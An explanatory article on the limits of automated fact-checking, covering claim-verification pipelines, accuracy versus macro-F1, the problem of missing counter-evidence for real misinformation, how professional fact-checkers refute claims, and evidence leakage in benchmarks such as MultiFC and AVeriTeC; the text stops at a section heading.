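# The limits of automated fact-checking when no counter-evidence exists

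## What an automated fact-checker does and what it assumes

Fact-checking means finding out whether a claim made in public is true. Publishers check their own articles before printing them. Organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes check what politicians say and what people share online, and publish their findings with reasons. An automated fact-checking system is software that attempts the same job. It takes a claim, gathers evidence, and gives a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted", with a justification. Researchers have worked on such systems for a little over a decade, mostly in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text.

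People want automated fact-checkers because checking by hand is slow. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) says a professional may need several hours or even days to check one claim. Its example is Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden "brought back nothing". To check it, a journalist has to find job figures for two administrations, judge the sources and decide which month to start counting from. PolitiFact counted about 450,000 jobs for Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 for Obama and Biden, but the second figure holds only if the count starts at the recovery from the Great Recession.

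Few people do this work. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) for the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries, down from 464 in 2024. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found about 38,000 articles carrying ClaimReview, a tag that marks fact-checks for search engines, in the first five months of 2025. That is about 250 a day worldwide, though the count leaves out organisations that do not use the tag.

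### From a stream of posts to a verdict

Most systems follow a sequence that Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed in 2014 and Guo and colleagues later developed into a framework. The first step, claim detection, takes a stream of social media posts or a debate transcript and either decides whether each sentence needs checking or ranks the sentences by how much they need it. A common criterion is whether the general public would want to know if the claim is true. A figure for COVID-19 cases in January qualifies, but "water is wet" does not. Some researchers instead ask whether a claim can be checked at all, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today" because nobody can collect the evidence.

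The next step, evidence retrieval, searches a collection (Wikipedia, a set of journal abstracts, the open web) for passages relevant to the claim and returns a short list. Older retrievers score passages by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words. Newer ones convert the claim and the passages into vectors and pick the passages whose vectors are closest to the claim's. Either way, most systems assume the collection is trustworthy.

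Verdict prediction then uses the claim and its passages to assign a label, and justification production explains the label to the reader. Guo and colleagues point out that a list of the passages is a weak justification because it doesn't show how they lead to the verdict. A fluent explanation can be worse, since it may have little to do with how the software arrived at its label.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a yearly research competition, also lists the task of finding out whether somebody has already checked the claim. This task, called claim matching, is useful because false claims are often repeated, but it does not help with a claim that is really new. The competition now includes the task of writing the full fact-checking article, given the claim, the verdict and the evidence.

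### A claim with its refutation ready

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) did more than any other dataset to establish this approach. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave annotators sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and had them write simple claims. The annotators then altered those claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping a person, thing or relation for a similar or dissimilar one, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, labelled the claim and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. The dataset contains 185,445 claims.

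One claim in the dataset reads "Telemundo is an English-language television network". Claim detection is unnecessary because the dataset supplies the claim. Retrieval finds the Wikipedia page whose title matches the name in the claim. The page's opening sentence describes Telemundo as an "American Spanish-language terrestrial television" network. This contradicts the claim, so the verdict is "refuted", and the sentence serves as the justification.

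Yin and Roth (2018), in *TwoWingOS*, report a case in which their early system found the right sentence but wrongly labelled the claim "supported". The correct label depended on the words "Spanish-language" and "English-language". Neither was in the system's vocabulary, so it represented each with random numbers. A current language model would be unlikely to make this mistake.

The order in which the two sentences were written matters more for real misinformation. The true one was in Wikipedia first, and an annotator presumably created the false one by changing a word. The counter-evidence, meaning evidence that shows a claim to be false or unfounded, was therefore in the collection before the claim existed.

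### How software assigns a label

FEVER labels each claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI), which is for evidence that neither supports nor refutes the claim. These three labels have become usual. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems never assess the evidence itself. The threshold for refutation is partly a convention. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to choose NEI for the claim that Shakira is Canadian if the evidence was that she is a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. Most people would reject the claim on that evidence, but the annotators were advised to keep "refuted" for something more explicit, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. Some later datasets add a label for conflicting evidence.

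To choose among the labels, a system treats the passage as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. This task is called textual entailment or natural language inference. A classifier trained on many labelled pairs converts the two texts into numbers and outputs a probability for each label, and the most probable label becomes the verdict. If the evidence consists of several sentences, the simplest method is to join them into one text. About 17% of FEVER's claims require combining sentences in this way. For example, to confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous American county, a system needs one page that names the county and another that gives its population rank.

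The "not enough info" (NEI) label causes trouble even in training. Annotators cannot mark a passage that settles nothing, so Thorne and colleagues had to make up their NEI examples. They trained one classifier on NEI claims paired with random Wikipedia sentences and another on NEI claims paired with sentences from the page closest to the claim. When given the correct evidence, the random-sentence version got 88% of labels right, against 81% for the other. In the full pipeline it did worse, getting both label and evidence right for 24% of claims, against 33%. Real searches return text that is on topic but uninformative, and the classifier trained on random sentences tended to mistake such text for support or refutation. On the final test, their best system got 50.9% of labels right, compared with about a third for guessing, and 31.9% when the evidence also had to be right.

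### Language models with a search attached

The pipeline has changed since 2018 and now usually ends with a large language model that reads a set of passages and returns a verdict, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: a program searches for passages related to the claim and adds them to the model's prompt before the model answers. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich, 2025) calls the system that won that year's main competition "a simple two-step RAG pipeline". It ran on a single graphics card and took at most a minute per claim. Other designs let the model trigger further searches when the first results don't settle the matter.

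A language model also uses what it recalls from training, its parametric knowledge. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured this by giving five openly available models only the claim and asking for "supports" or "refutes". On a balanced sample from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables, the models were right 61% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With the annotators' evidence added, they reached 76% to 82%. These models are fairly small by current standards, and larger ones presumably remember more. But parametric knowledge is of doubtful help, because it includes nothing about events later than the training data. And when a verdict on an older claim is right, an observer cannot easily tell whether the evidence contributed to it.

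### Accuracy and macro-F1

Researchers report the performance of these systems in two ways that can differ widely. Accuracy is the share of claims that receive the right label. Macro-F1 starts from each label separately. For "refuted", say, precision is the share of claims the system labelled refuted that deserve it, recall is the share of the refuted claims that the system caught, and F1 combines the two:

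F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a test has 100 claims, of which 80 are refuted, 10 supported and 10 NEI. One system answers "refuted" every time. Another correctly labels 60 of the 80 refuted claims and 8 of the 10 in each of the other groups, with its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong labels. The second system's recall for "supported" is 8/10, but its precision is only 8/19 because it also wrongly labels 11 other claims "supported". Its F1 for that label is therefore 0.55.

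| System | Accuracy | F1 refuted | F1 supported | F1 NEI | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Uses all three labels | 76% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

A system that checks nothing can have higher accuracy than one that does, by always giving the most common label. Macro-F1, which weights every label equally, can be much lower than accuracy in practice. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four datasets. One dataset, AVeriTeC, contains real claims from fact-checking organisations, most of them refuted or supported. The best system on AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY, had an accuracy of 70.9% but a macro-F1 of 48.2%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with more even labels, its two scores were nearly equal, at 70.2% and 70.0%.

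The NEI and conflicting evidence labels lower the average score on AVeriTeC. Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 competition on that dataset scored above 0.1 on them. A system also needs the NEI label when nobody has yet published anything on a claim, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will handle new misinformation.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

Usmanova and colleagues also replaced the search results with evidence that human annotators had chosen. The accuracy of two language models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and they concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That is a fair conclusion for these datasets, but it holds for claims in general only if there is evidence to retrieve.

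In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) point out that automated fact-checkers assume a claim's content is enough to find evidence for or against it in a trusted collection. This works with FEVER, even when the claim contains few clues. "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" does not mention Hawaii, but a search for Kauai turns up a sentence that places it there. Glockner and colleagues contrast such claims with one that really circulated, "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". Before fact-checkers took it up, no document stated that making the vaccine would not kill sharks, because nobody had had a reason to write one.

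This is the problem of missing counter-evidence, and it affects far more than claims about sharks. By Glockner and colleagues' count, professional fact-checkers refuted only about a quarter of the false claims in the sample with evidence that directly contradicted them. The problem also affects how to interpret every published score, because testing a system on claims whose refutations are in its collection doesn't measure what it does when the refutation is missing.

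The other complaint is a lack of trustworthiness, which would remain even if every claim had its counter-evidence. SANCTUARY's macro-F1 fell from 70% on SciFact to 31% on ClimateCheck, where the claims are social media posts about the climate and the evidence comes from 394,000 scientific abstracts. Whoever deploys such a system does not know in advance which sort of claim it will receive. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) reports that developers have also seldom tested their tools on claims less than a day old, which fact-checkers face each morning. Fact-checkers themselves are wary. More than half of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed have built AI tools into their work, but only 5.8% expect AI to take the lead in it within three years, down from 12.9% the year before.

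## How professional fact-checkers refute claims that nothing contradicts

Glockner and colleagues open their analysis with a claim linking the COVID-19 vaccine to the deaths of half a million sharks, which the Facebook page "Unknown Facts" posted on 19 December 2021. The post named no vaccine and didn't explain why making one would kill sharks. In the PolitiFact article *The COVID-19 vaccines won't lead to the deaths of a half million sharks*, Nguyen (2022) identified squalene as the likely reason. Some vaccines contain this oily compound to strengthen the immune response, and shark liver is a rich source of it. Nguyen then checked the ingredients and found that none of the nine COVID-19 vaccines approved at the time contained squalene. Three of the 137 candidates in development did, but none of those three was near approval.

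An ingredient list doesn't mention sharks, so it refutes the claim only if the claim was based on squalene. If the poster had believed that laboratories test vaccines on sharks, the ingredients would be irrelevant. Nguyen therefore refuted the assumption behind the claim without showing that no sharks would die, and it is hard to imagine a document that would show that directly.

The half-million figure came from Shark Allies, a conservation group. Snopes got the calculation from the group's researcher, Josh Soll. The two common squalene additives contain about 10 milligrams per dose, and a tonne of squalene takes 2,500 to 3,000 sharks. One dose each for 7.8 billion people would take about 80 tonnes, or 200,000 to 240,000 sharks, so half a million corresponds to roughly two doses each. The estimate assumed that everyone on Earth would be vaccinated and that every dose would contain shark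 squalene. The Daily Telegraph printed the number without the caveats, and other outlets picked it up. Campbell (2020) reported it at Euronews under the headline *Half a million sharks could be killed for Covid-19 vaccine, say experts*. Software searching the news that week would have found support for the claim and probably nothing against it.

That changed on 13 October 2020, when the New York Times ran an article headlined "Coronavirus Vaccine Makers Are Not Mass-Slaughtering Sharks", which Nguyen lists among the sources. This rebuttal was fourteen months old by the time of the Facebook post, so a system could have found it. The example therefore fits the argument of Glockner and colleagues much better in September 2020 than at the time of the post they took it from. Nguyen's own refutation wasn't available in 2020 either, because nobody knew which vaccines people would get. According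 to Snopes, at least five of the 193 candidates then under evaluation used shark squalene.

### Why false claims gather where information is scarce

The shark claim spread most when many people were asking about vaccines and few could answer. Glockner and colleagues think misinformation typically surges when demand for information exceeds the supply of credible answers, and false answers fill the gap. If they are right, missing counter-evidence is often part of the reason a false claim spreads, and a larger document collection won't provide that evidence.

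Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* describes how manipulators exploit search queries that return few or no results, which it calls data voids. Most voids do no harm until something, such as breaking news or a reporter's unfamiliar phrase, leads many people to search for the same words. Manipulators can then publish before legitimate news organisations do. They can also create a void by inventing a term, publishing pages that use it, and getting the news media to repeat it so that people look it up. Old terms are also vulnerable, because writers tend to stop using them long before searchers do. An automated fact-checker that searches for the wording of a new claim may likewise retrieve mostly pages by people who believe the claim or want others to believe it.

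Chatbots may have the same weakness. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four of them about narratives linked to the Kremlin, using 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites in 8%. Some researchers had suspected Russia of flooding the web to influence language models. Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of that and thought that gaps in credible information were a better explanation, though 13 prompts are too few to settle the question. Glockner and colleagues cite older evidence from ordinary search. When Baly and colleagues collected web documents about false claims in Arabic in 2018, more of the documents agreed with the claims than disagreed.

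Scarce counter-evidence can't be the only explanation, though, because politicians also say false things that anyone with a transcript can disprove. The next question is how common these easy cases are.

### What fact-checkers did with 75 false claims

Glockner and colleagues drew 100 claims that PolitiFact and Snopes had rated mostly false or worse, 50 from each organisation. Half came from a dataset of claims made before 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 that a text-based system does not attempt, including a photograph of a "newly hatched baby dragon" and a message that Serena Williams supposedly posted. For each of the other 75, they read the whole fact-checking article and asked whether the refutation depended on knowing what the claimant had relied on, and which strategy it mainly used.

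| Main strategy | Depends on the claimant's source? | Before 2019 | 2020–21 | Total | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local counter-evidence | Yes | 19 | 16 | 35 | 46.7% |
| Global counter-evidence | No | 10 | 10 | 20 | 26.7% |
| Non-credible source | Yes | 9 | 5 | 14 | 18.7% |
| No supporting evidence | No | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6.7% |
| Other (expert statements only) | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.3% |

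Global counter-evidence makes a claim impossible or untenable, whatever the claimant relied on. In June 2020 Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, said of his press events in May, "I would never be asked about coronavirus". Sherman (2020), in *DeSantis falsely claims he was never asked about COVID-19*, read the transcripts and found at least a dozen occasions when reporters had asked, even at events about judicial appointments and a road project. Few of the 20 claims in this group were this simple to refute. A harder one was that illegal immigration "wasn't a subject that was on anybody's mind" until Trump raised it when announcing his candidacy. To refute that, a checker has to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after it.

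Local counter-evidence defeats the claimant's reason for the claim, as the ingredient lists did with the sharks. In another example, posts claimed that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022. Snopes' *Are Biden and Dems Planning to 'Spy' on Bank and Cash App Accounts?* connects the claim to the American Rescue Plan, a stimulus law. The law lowered the threshold at which payment apps must report a user's receipts for goods and services to the tax authority, from $20,000 and 200 payments to $600. Calling this tax rule spying is a stretch. But nothing in the law denies that the government will spy on anyone, so a reader who didn't know the posts were about this law could not use it to refute them.

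In 14 cases, the fact-checkers found that the claim came from an untrustworthy source. After the 2017 attack in Barcelona, a website reported that one of the suspects was Barack Obama's cousin. Gillin (2017), in *Barcelona terrorist related to Barack Obama, fake news site falsely says*, found the same story, published two days earlier, on a site with a notice describing everything on it as "a satirical work of fiction".

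The fact-checkers rejected five claims because no trustworthy evidence supported them. PolitiFact used the same method in *Ron DeSantis mandated COVID-19 vaccines in Florida?*, which checks a claim from outside the sample. Its reporters reviewed more than two dozen of DeSantis's press releases and news conferences about the vaccine rollout and found no mandate. When such an absence is enough for a verdict is a separate question.

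The strategies overlap. According to a 2020 rumour, a federal court had ruled that Obama could be "charged as a terrorist". Atienza (2020), in *Did A Federal Court Rule That Barack Obama 'Can Be Charged As A Terrorist'?*, pointed out that the media would have covered such a ruling extensively and that no record of it existed, and also traced the rumour to a satire site. Annotators could classify this refutation as either "no supporting evidence" or "non-credible source". Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one main strategy is sometimes ambiguous. They checked agreement in a small pilot, in which two of them agreed on nine of ten claims.

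The sample is also small. If the 75 claims were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share refuted with global counter-evidence would run from about 18% to 38%. For the 49 claims (65.3%) whose refutation depended on the claimant's source, it would run from 54% to 75%. It is therefore fairly safe to say that this second group is a majority for these two organisations, but its exact share is uncertain, and the differences between the older and newer claims could easily be due to chance. PolitiFact and Snopes mostly check claims from English-speaking countries with plentiful, trusted government records. Where such records are poor, global counter-evidence may be even rarer.

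Fact-checkers also mostly choose false claims to check. Glockner and colleagues report that less than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. In *Fact-check?* (2026), 11% of PolitiFact articles and 29% of Snopes articles had a verdict of true or mostly true. The strategy analysis left out true claims, so it can't show how often the same methods would wrongly refute them.

A more serious weakness is that a published article records how a fact-checker refuted a claim but omits other ways that might have worked. Gillin didn't need to search the Obama family tree after finding the satire notice, but a genealogist might have found global counter-evidence there. Fact-checkers used global counter-evidence to refute 26.7% of the claims, so the share that could have been refuted this way is probably higher. Glockner and colleagues released the data from their manual analysis in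 July 2025, so others can now check the coding, although that won't reveal evidence nobody looked for.

### Evidence that needs a link to the claimant

The 49 refutations all had what Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee, the assurance that a piece of evidence either is what the claimant based the claim on or refers to the same thing. With that assurance, fact-checkers can refute a claim without contradicting evidence by showing that it doesn't follow from its source or that the source is worthless.

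To get this assurance, a checker needs the claim's original context, such as the post, its date, the attached picture and the accounts that shared it earlier. Glockner and colleagues call this second requirement context availability, which means having enough context to understand the claim unambiguously and, where necessary, to trace it and its sources across platforms. Researchers who copy a claim into a dataset as one sentence usually leave out most of this context.

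These requirements are ordinary practice for journalists. Glockner and colleagues cite a handbook that puts the question "How do you know that?" at the heart of verification. A fact-checker interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) described always trying to find "the most primary, most original source". Sherman had the transcripts but still asked DeSantis's office which events the governor had meant, and got no reply.

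Refuting a claimant's argument shows that the claim is unfounded, not that it is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Fact-checkers deal with this through a rule about the burden of proof, which PolitiFact places on the person making the statement. That is reasonable for a public accusation, but it means that "refuted" can mean either false or unfounded, and a reader of an automated verdict would want to know which one applies.

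### The circularity argument

Glockner and colleagues conclude from the strategy counts that a system working only from a claim's wording cannot provide the source guarantee, so it can refute a claim only with global counter-evidence. They argue that better search would not change this. One of their examples is the claim that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was about gas extraction.

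1. The system has the claim's text and a collection of trusted documents. It finds a report of a Dutch protest against gas extraction.
2. The report doesn't contradict the claim, since there could have been two protests.
3. The report refutes the claim only if both describe the same protest.
4. Judging by the texts alone, they describe different protests, because the stated causes differ. The system could treat them as the same only if it already took the claim's description to be wrong.
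5. So it must know that the claim is false before it can link the claim to the report, and it needs that link to find out that the claim is false.

Atienza (2022), in *Does This Video Show A Protest Against COVID-19 Restrictions In The Netherlands?*, checked a Facebook video of people marching with lit objects. A reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, led to a Twitter account that had posted the original with references to Groningen. The march was against gas extraction. But the Netherlands had also seen a wave of protests against lockdowns that month, so a system given only the sentence "people in Holland protest against COVID-19 measures" would have found good evidence for it and labelled it "supported". That label is correct for the sentence alone, but the post was false because it paired the sentence with a video of a different protest.

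Atienza used a picture to get the link from something other than the claim's content. This is one of two ways out of the circle that Glockner and colleagues allow. The other is to find global counter-evidence, which makes the link unnecessary. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first step, which fairly describes the research systems of 2022, since most of them received only a bare sentence, but does not apply to all software. A program that can open the original post, follow its links, compare dates and search for the image can get out of the circle the same way Atienza did.

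The fourth step is also too strong as a general rule, because some claims name their source. Glockner and colleagues give "The Democratic health care plan is a government takeover of our health programs" as an example of a claim that needs the source guarantee, but the claim itself identifies the document to read. A text-only system could look up the plan without first judging whether the claim is true, though deciding what counts as a takeover would still be hard.

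Human fact-checkers don't always have a guarantee either. The shark post cited nothing, and Nguyen wrote only that the Shark Allies statement "seems to be the basis" of it. Nguyen inferred this from the content, because two texts with the same unusual number of sharks and the same vaccine probably have a common origin. The inference would be just as good if the claim were true, so it isn't circular. Software can make the same kind of inference and report the link as probable. But a system that links texts too readily may treat two separate events as one, and then refute a true report of one with an account of the other. Knowing that most claims reaching fact-checkers are false doesn't help, because it doesn't show which document a particular claim came from.

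The original conclusion holds in a narrower form that is still important. A system that sees only a claim's wording cannot escape the circle if that wording neither names a source nor carries a distinctive trace of one. Glockner and colleagues did not count how many of the 49 claims are like that. A system that does escape the circle may still fail to refute the claim. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from the studies that false claims misrepresented. The models had difficulty refuting the claims, and the passages sometimes misled them into accepting a false claim as true.

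### Choosing a route

A claim's wording is a poor guide to which strategy will work. "90% of rural women and 55% of all women are illiterate in Morocco" looks like a matter for official statistics. But no comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers refuted the claim because it relied on a decade-old report from USAID, the American aid agency. A checker, human or automated, has to try one route and move to another when it fails. Glockner and colleagues do not rank their strategies, but what each one requires suggests an order:

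1. Record the claim with its surroundings: who made it, when, in answer to what, and with which links or pictures. Look for an existing fact-check of the same claim.
2. Ask what kind of record would make the claim impossible, such as a transcript or an official count, and search for it. If it exists and covers the same time and place, the claim is refuted and the claimant's reasons don't matter.
3. Otherwise, find out what the claim rests on. Follow its links, look for the earliest copy, search for unusual numbers or phrases, and ask the claimant. Note whether the link to the source is certain or only likely.
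4. Judge the source. If it is satire or invention, the claim has lost its basis, but check whether anyone credible reports the same thing independently.
5. If the source is sound, compare it with the claim. Where the claim goes beyond the source, identify the extra assumption and test it, as Nguyen did with squalene.
6. If no source turns up, ask whether a true claim of this kind would have left a record in the places searched. If it would, the absence counts against the claim. If not, the verdict is "not enough information".

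Fact-checkers look for global counter-evidence early because it needs no link to the claimant and gives the strongest verdict. The third step probably takes the most work, since it can require following a claim across several platforms. An automated system that receives only a sentence has to skip most of that step, so it will reach the last step with many claims that a journalist could have refuted.

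## Testing whether a benchmark gives the answer away

A fact-checking benchmark is a set of claims with known verdicts, usually with evidence attached, that researchers use to score their systems. If no document contradicts most real misinformation, a system that looks for contradictions should do badly on real claims. Some systems have scored well anyway, and one explanation is that the evidence in the benchmark included the verdict.

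The best-studied case is MultiFC, a 2019 dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with Google search results for each claim as evidence. For "Google Earth Finds SOS From Woman Stranded on Deserted Island", one result came from the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction and included the words "The story is a hoax". A classifier can label this claim correctly by learning that "hoax" usually goes with "false". That would not help when the story first appeared, before Truth or Fiction had written about it.

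### Sufficient and unleaked evidence

Glockner and colleagues set two requirements for the evidence in a realistic benchmark. It must be sufficient, meaning that a person could use it to justify the verdict. It must also be unleaked, meaning that it contains no information that existed only after somebody had checked the claim.

A publication date doesn't settle whether evidence is leaked in this sense. In April 2018 fact-checkers refuted a claim that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. A report of the actual birth a week later doesn't draw on the fact-check, but Glockner and colleagues count it as leaked because it was new information. They accept a late report on a Coca-Cola campaign because it describes the campaign without mentioning the false claim about it or the fact-check. Later studies mostly use a stricter rule and admit only point-in-time evidence, the documents that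 were available when the claim was made. Applying this rule requires the dates of the claim and the document, which are hard to get, but no judgement about where the information came from.

Glockner and colleagues then rated 16 datasets. Ten of them contained real misinformation, and none of the ten met both requirements.

| Claims and evidence | Datasets | Sufficient? | Unleaked? |
|---|---|---|---|
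| False claims generated or paraphrased for the dataset | 6 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Real claims, evidence from the fact-checking article | 2 | Yes | No |
| Real claims, evidence from reference works or from documents the fact-checkers used | 5 | No | Yes |
| Real claims, evidence from a web search | 3 | No | No |

The two requirements conflict in practice. One dataset in the third row is built from the original documents that Snopes quoted in its articles. Annotators found that 45.5% of these passages neither supported nor opposed the claim, and most of the rest supported it, although most of the claims were false. This would be expected if fact-checkers mainly refute the claimant's reasoning. For example, a list of vaccine ingredients has no apparent connection to sharks until an article explains it, and a dataset that omits the article to avoid leakage also omits the explanation. The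 "insufficient" ratings are less certain for two other datasets in that row, which have no annotations showing how the evidence relates to the claims.

### How much of MultiFC was leaked

To measure the leakage, Glockner and colleagues checked the search results that MultiFC supplies as evidence for its 16,244 false claims. They flagged a result if its address belonged to one of 19 fact-checking sites or if its text contained an expression such as "hoax" or "fact-check". At least one result was flagged for 69.7% of the claims. Only 55.6% had a result from a fact-checking site, so blocking those sites would have missed more than 2,000 claims with other signs of leakage. One was a rumour that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group. Its search results included a Pinterest page that called the story fake news.

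Flagging by pattern produces false positives and misses some leaks. When Glockner and colleagues read the flagged results for 100 claims, 83.9% of the results were actually leaked, and 97 of the claims had at least one leak. Some of the false positives were articles about politicians complaining of "fake news". Among 100 claims with nothing flagged, 32 had leaks that the patterns missed. Together these checks suggest that about 77% of the false claims had leaked evidence.

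The unflagged claims also suggest what a search finds when fact-checks are mostly absent. Only 15 of the 100 had unleaked evidence against them. For 40, the search returned something that supported the false claim, and in 35 of those cases the supporting page was misinformation.

Glockner and colleagues next trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict verdicts from the search results. They scored it with micro-F1, which gives common labels more weight than macro-F1 does. On PolitiFact claims, which have six possible verdicts, a model that read the full results without the claim scored 59.2 where there was leaked evidence and 23.0 where none had been detected, a gap of 36 points. Adding the claim gave 59.3 and 25.9, a gap of 33 points.

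These comparisons use different claims in each group, and the groups differ in their mix of verdicts. On Snopes, 73% of the claims with leaks were rated simply "false", compared with 56% of the others, so a model that tends to predict "false" will do better on the first group even if the leaks don't help it. To control for this, Glockner and colleagues tested the model on claims with both kinds of evidence, giving it only the leaked results or only the unleaked ones. On 2,103 PolitiFact claims, it scored 57.9 with the leaked results and 25.8 with the unleaked ones, so the large gap was not due to the mix of verdicts. On Snopes, the scores were 66.0 and 61.6, and macro-F1 hardly changed.

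The case against MultiFC as a test of new claims therefore rests mainly on the PolitiFact results. A model that read only the claim scored 28.9 on the same PolitiFact claims, slightly better than the model given unleaked evidence. This doesn't prove that the unleaked evidence was useless, because the model given that evidence had been trained on data full of leaks, which would have done little to teach it to use anything else.

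### How AVeriTeC tried to prevent leakage

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, set out to build a dataset of real claims that met both requirements. They started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims, each with questions and answers that set out the evidence. Each claim went through these stages:

1. An annotator extracted the claim from the article and added missing context. "We have 21 million unemployed", for instance, needs a country.
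2. A second annotator turned the fact-checker's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a provisional verdict. The article itself could not serve as evidence. The annotator could use pages it linked to, or a Google search that showed only pages published before the claim.
3. A third annotator, who had not seen the article, chose a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they differed again the claim was dropped.

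The third stage tests whether the evidence is sufficient. It partly addresses the problem in the Snopes dataset because the questions record how each document relates to the claim.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also ordered the data by date, so that the training claims end in August 2020 and the test claims run from November 2020 to December 2021. They pointed out that a language model whose training data ended before the test period could not have seen the outcomes. This safeguard worked for some models in 2023, but current models have trained on text from well after 2021.

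The benchmark's paper calls its protection against later evidence "approximate". When annotators couldn't find the date of a claim, they used the date of the fact-check, which may be several days later, and Google sometimes misdates pages. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. Anyone could have read that earlier fact-check when the claim appeared, so it doesn't count as leaked later evidence, but a system that uses it is matching an old claim, not refuting a new one.

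Other datasets have similar defences. *AVerImaTeC* applies date limits and sufficiency checks to 1,297 claims that combine text and images. QuanTemp++, from *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), blocks more than 150 fact-checking domains and relies on Google's "before:" filter to exclude later pages.

### Dating the evidence again

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested how well these defences had worked. For the AVeriTeC claims labelled supported or refuted, they tried to find the publication date of every page behind the 5,565 answers. The most reliable signs were dates in the web address and in the page's metadata. They found a trustworthy date for 2,232 answers, about 40%, and 419 of these answers (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues describe the date filter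 only for the search bar, so some of the later pages may have been linked from fact-checking articles.

For another 40% of answers, Lu and Setiawan knew only when the Internet Archive had saved a copy of the page. A copy saved before the claim shows that the page already existed, but a later copy doesn't show whether the page was published before or after the claim. They therefore left pages with only a later copy out of the point-in-time evidence, along with the remaining fifth of answers, which had no date.

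They then gave Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, each claim with up to five answers and asked for a verdict. With only point-in-time evidence it was right 78.2% of the time. With evidence of any date it reached 84.4%, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. For 54% of the claims, however, no evidence could be shown to predate the claim, so the model received nothing in the first condition and something in the second. Separating the two groups gives a different picture:

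| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | Evidence of any date | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence shown to predate the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| Some evidence shown to predate the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Lu and Setiawan treat the 3.1 points as the most that strict hindsight can explain. That figure applies only to the second group, which contributes about 1.4 points of the overall 6.3-point gain. The other 4.9 come from claims for which the model went from no evidence to some. Part of that could be hindsight too, since some of the undated pages were probably later than the claim, but others were ordinary pages that a fact-checker could have read in time. Only 7.7% of the answers in the unrestricted condition were demonstrably later than the claim. The experiment shows that late evidence is present and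 that scores rise when it is allowed, but not how much of the rise is due to hindsight.

Many of the missing dates belong to social media posts and paywalled pages, so we also can't conclude that 54% of the claims had no evidence when people made them. Lu and Setiawan did not check a sample of their recovered dates by hand.

The same comparison on QuanTemp++ showed almost no difference in accuracy. About 91% of the evidence passed the date test, and 70% of claims received identical evidence in both conditions. These results suggest that the date filter worked, although many of the dates in the test came from search-engine snippets. If the search engine was wrong about when a page appeared, both the filter and the test could miss the error.

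### Why date filters let later information through

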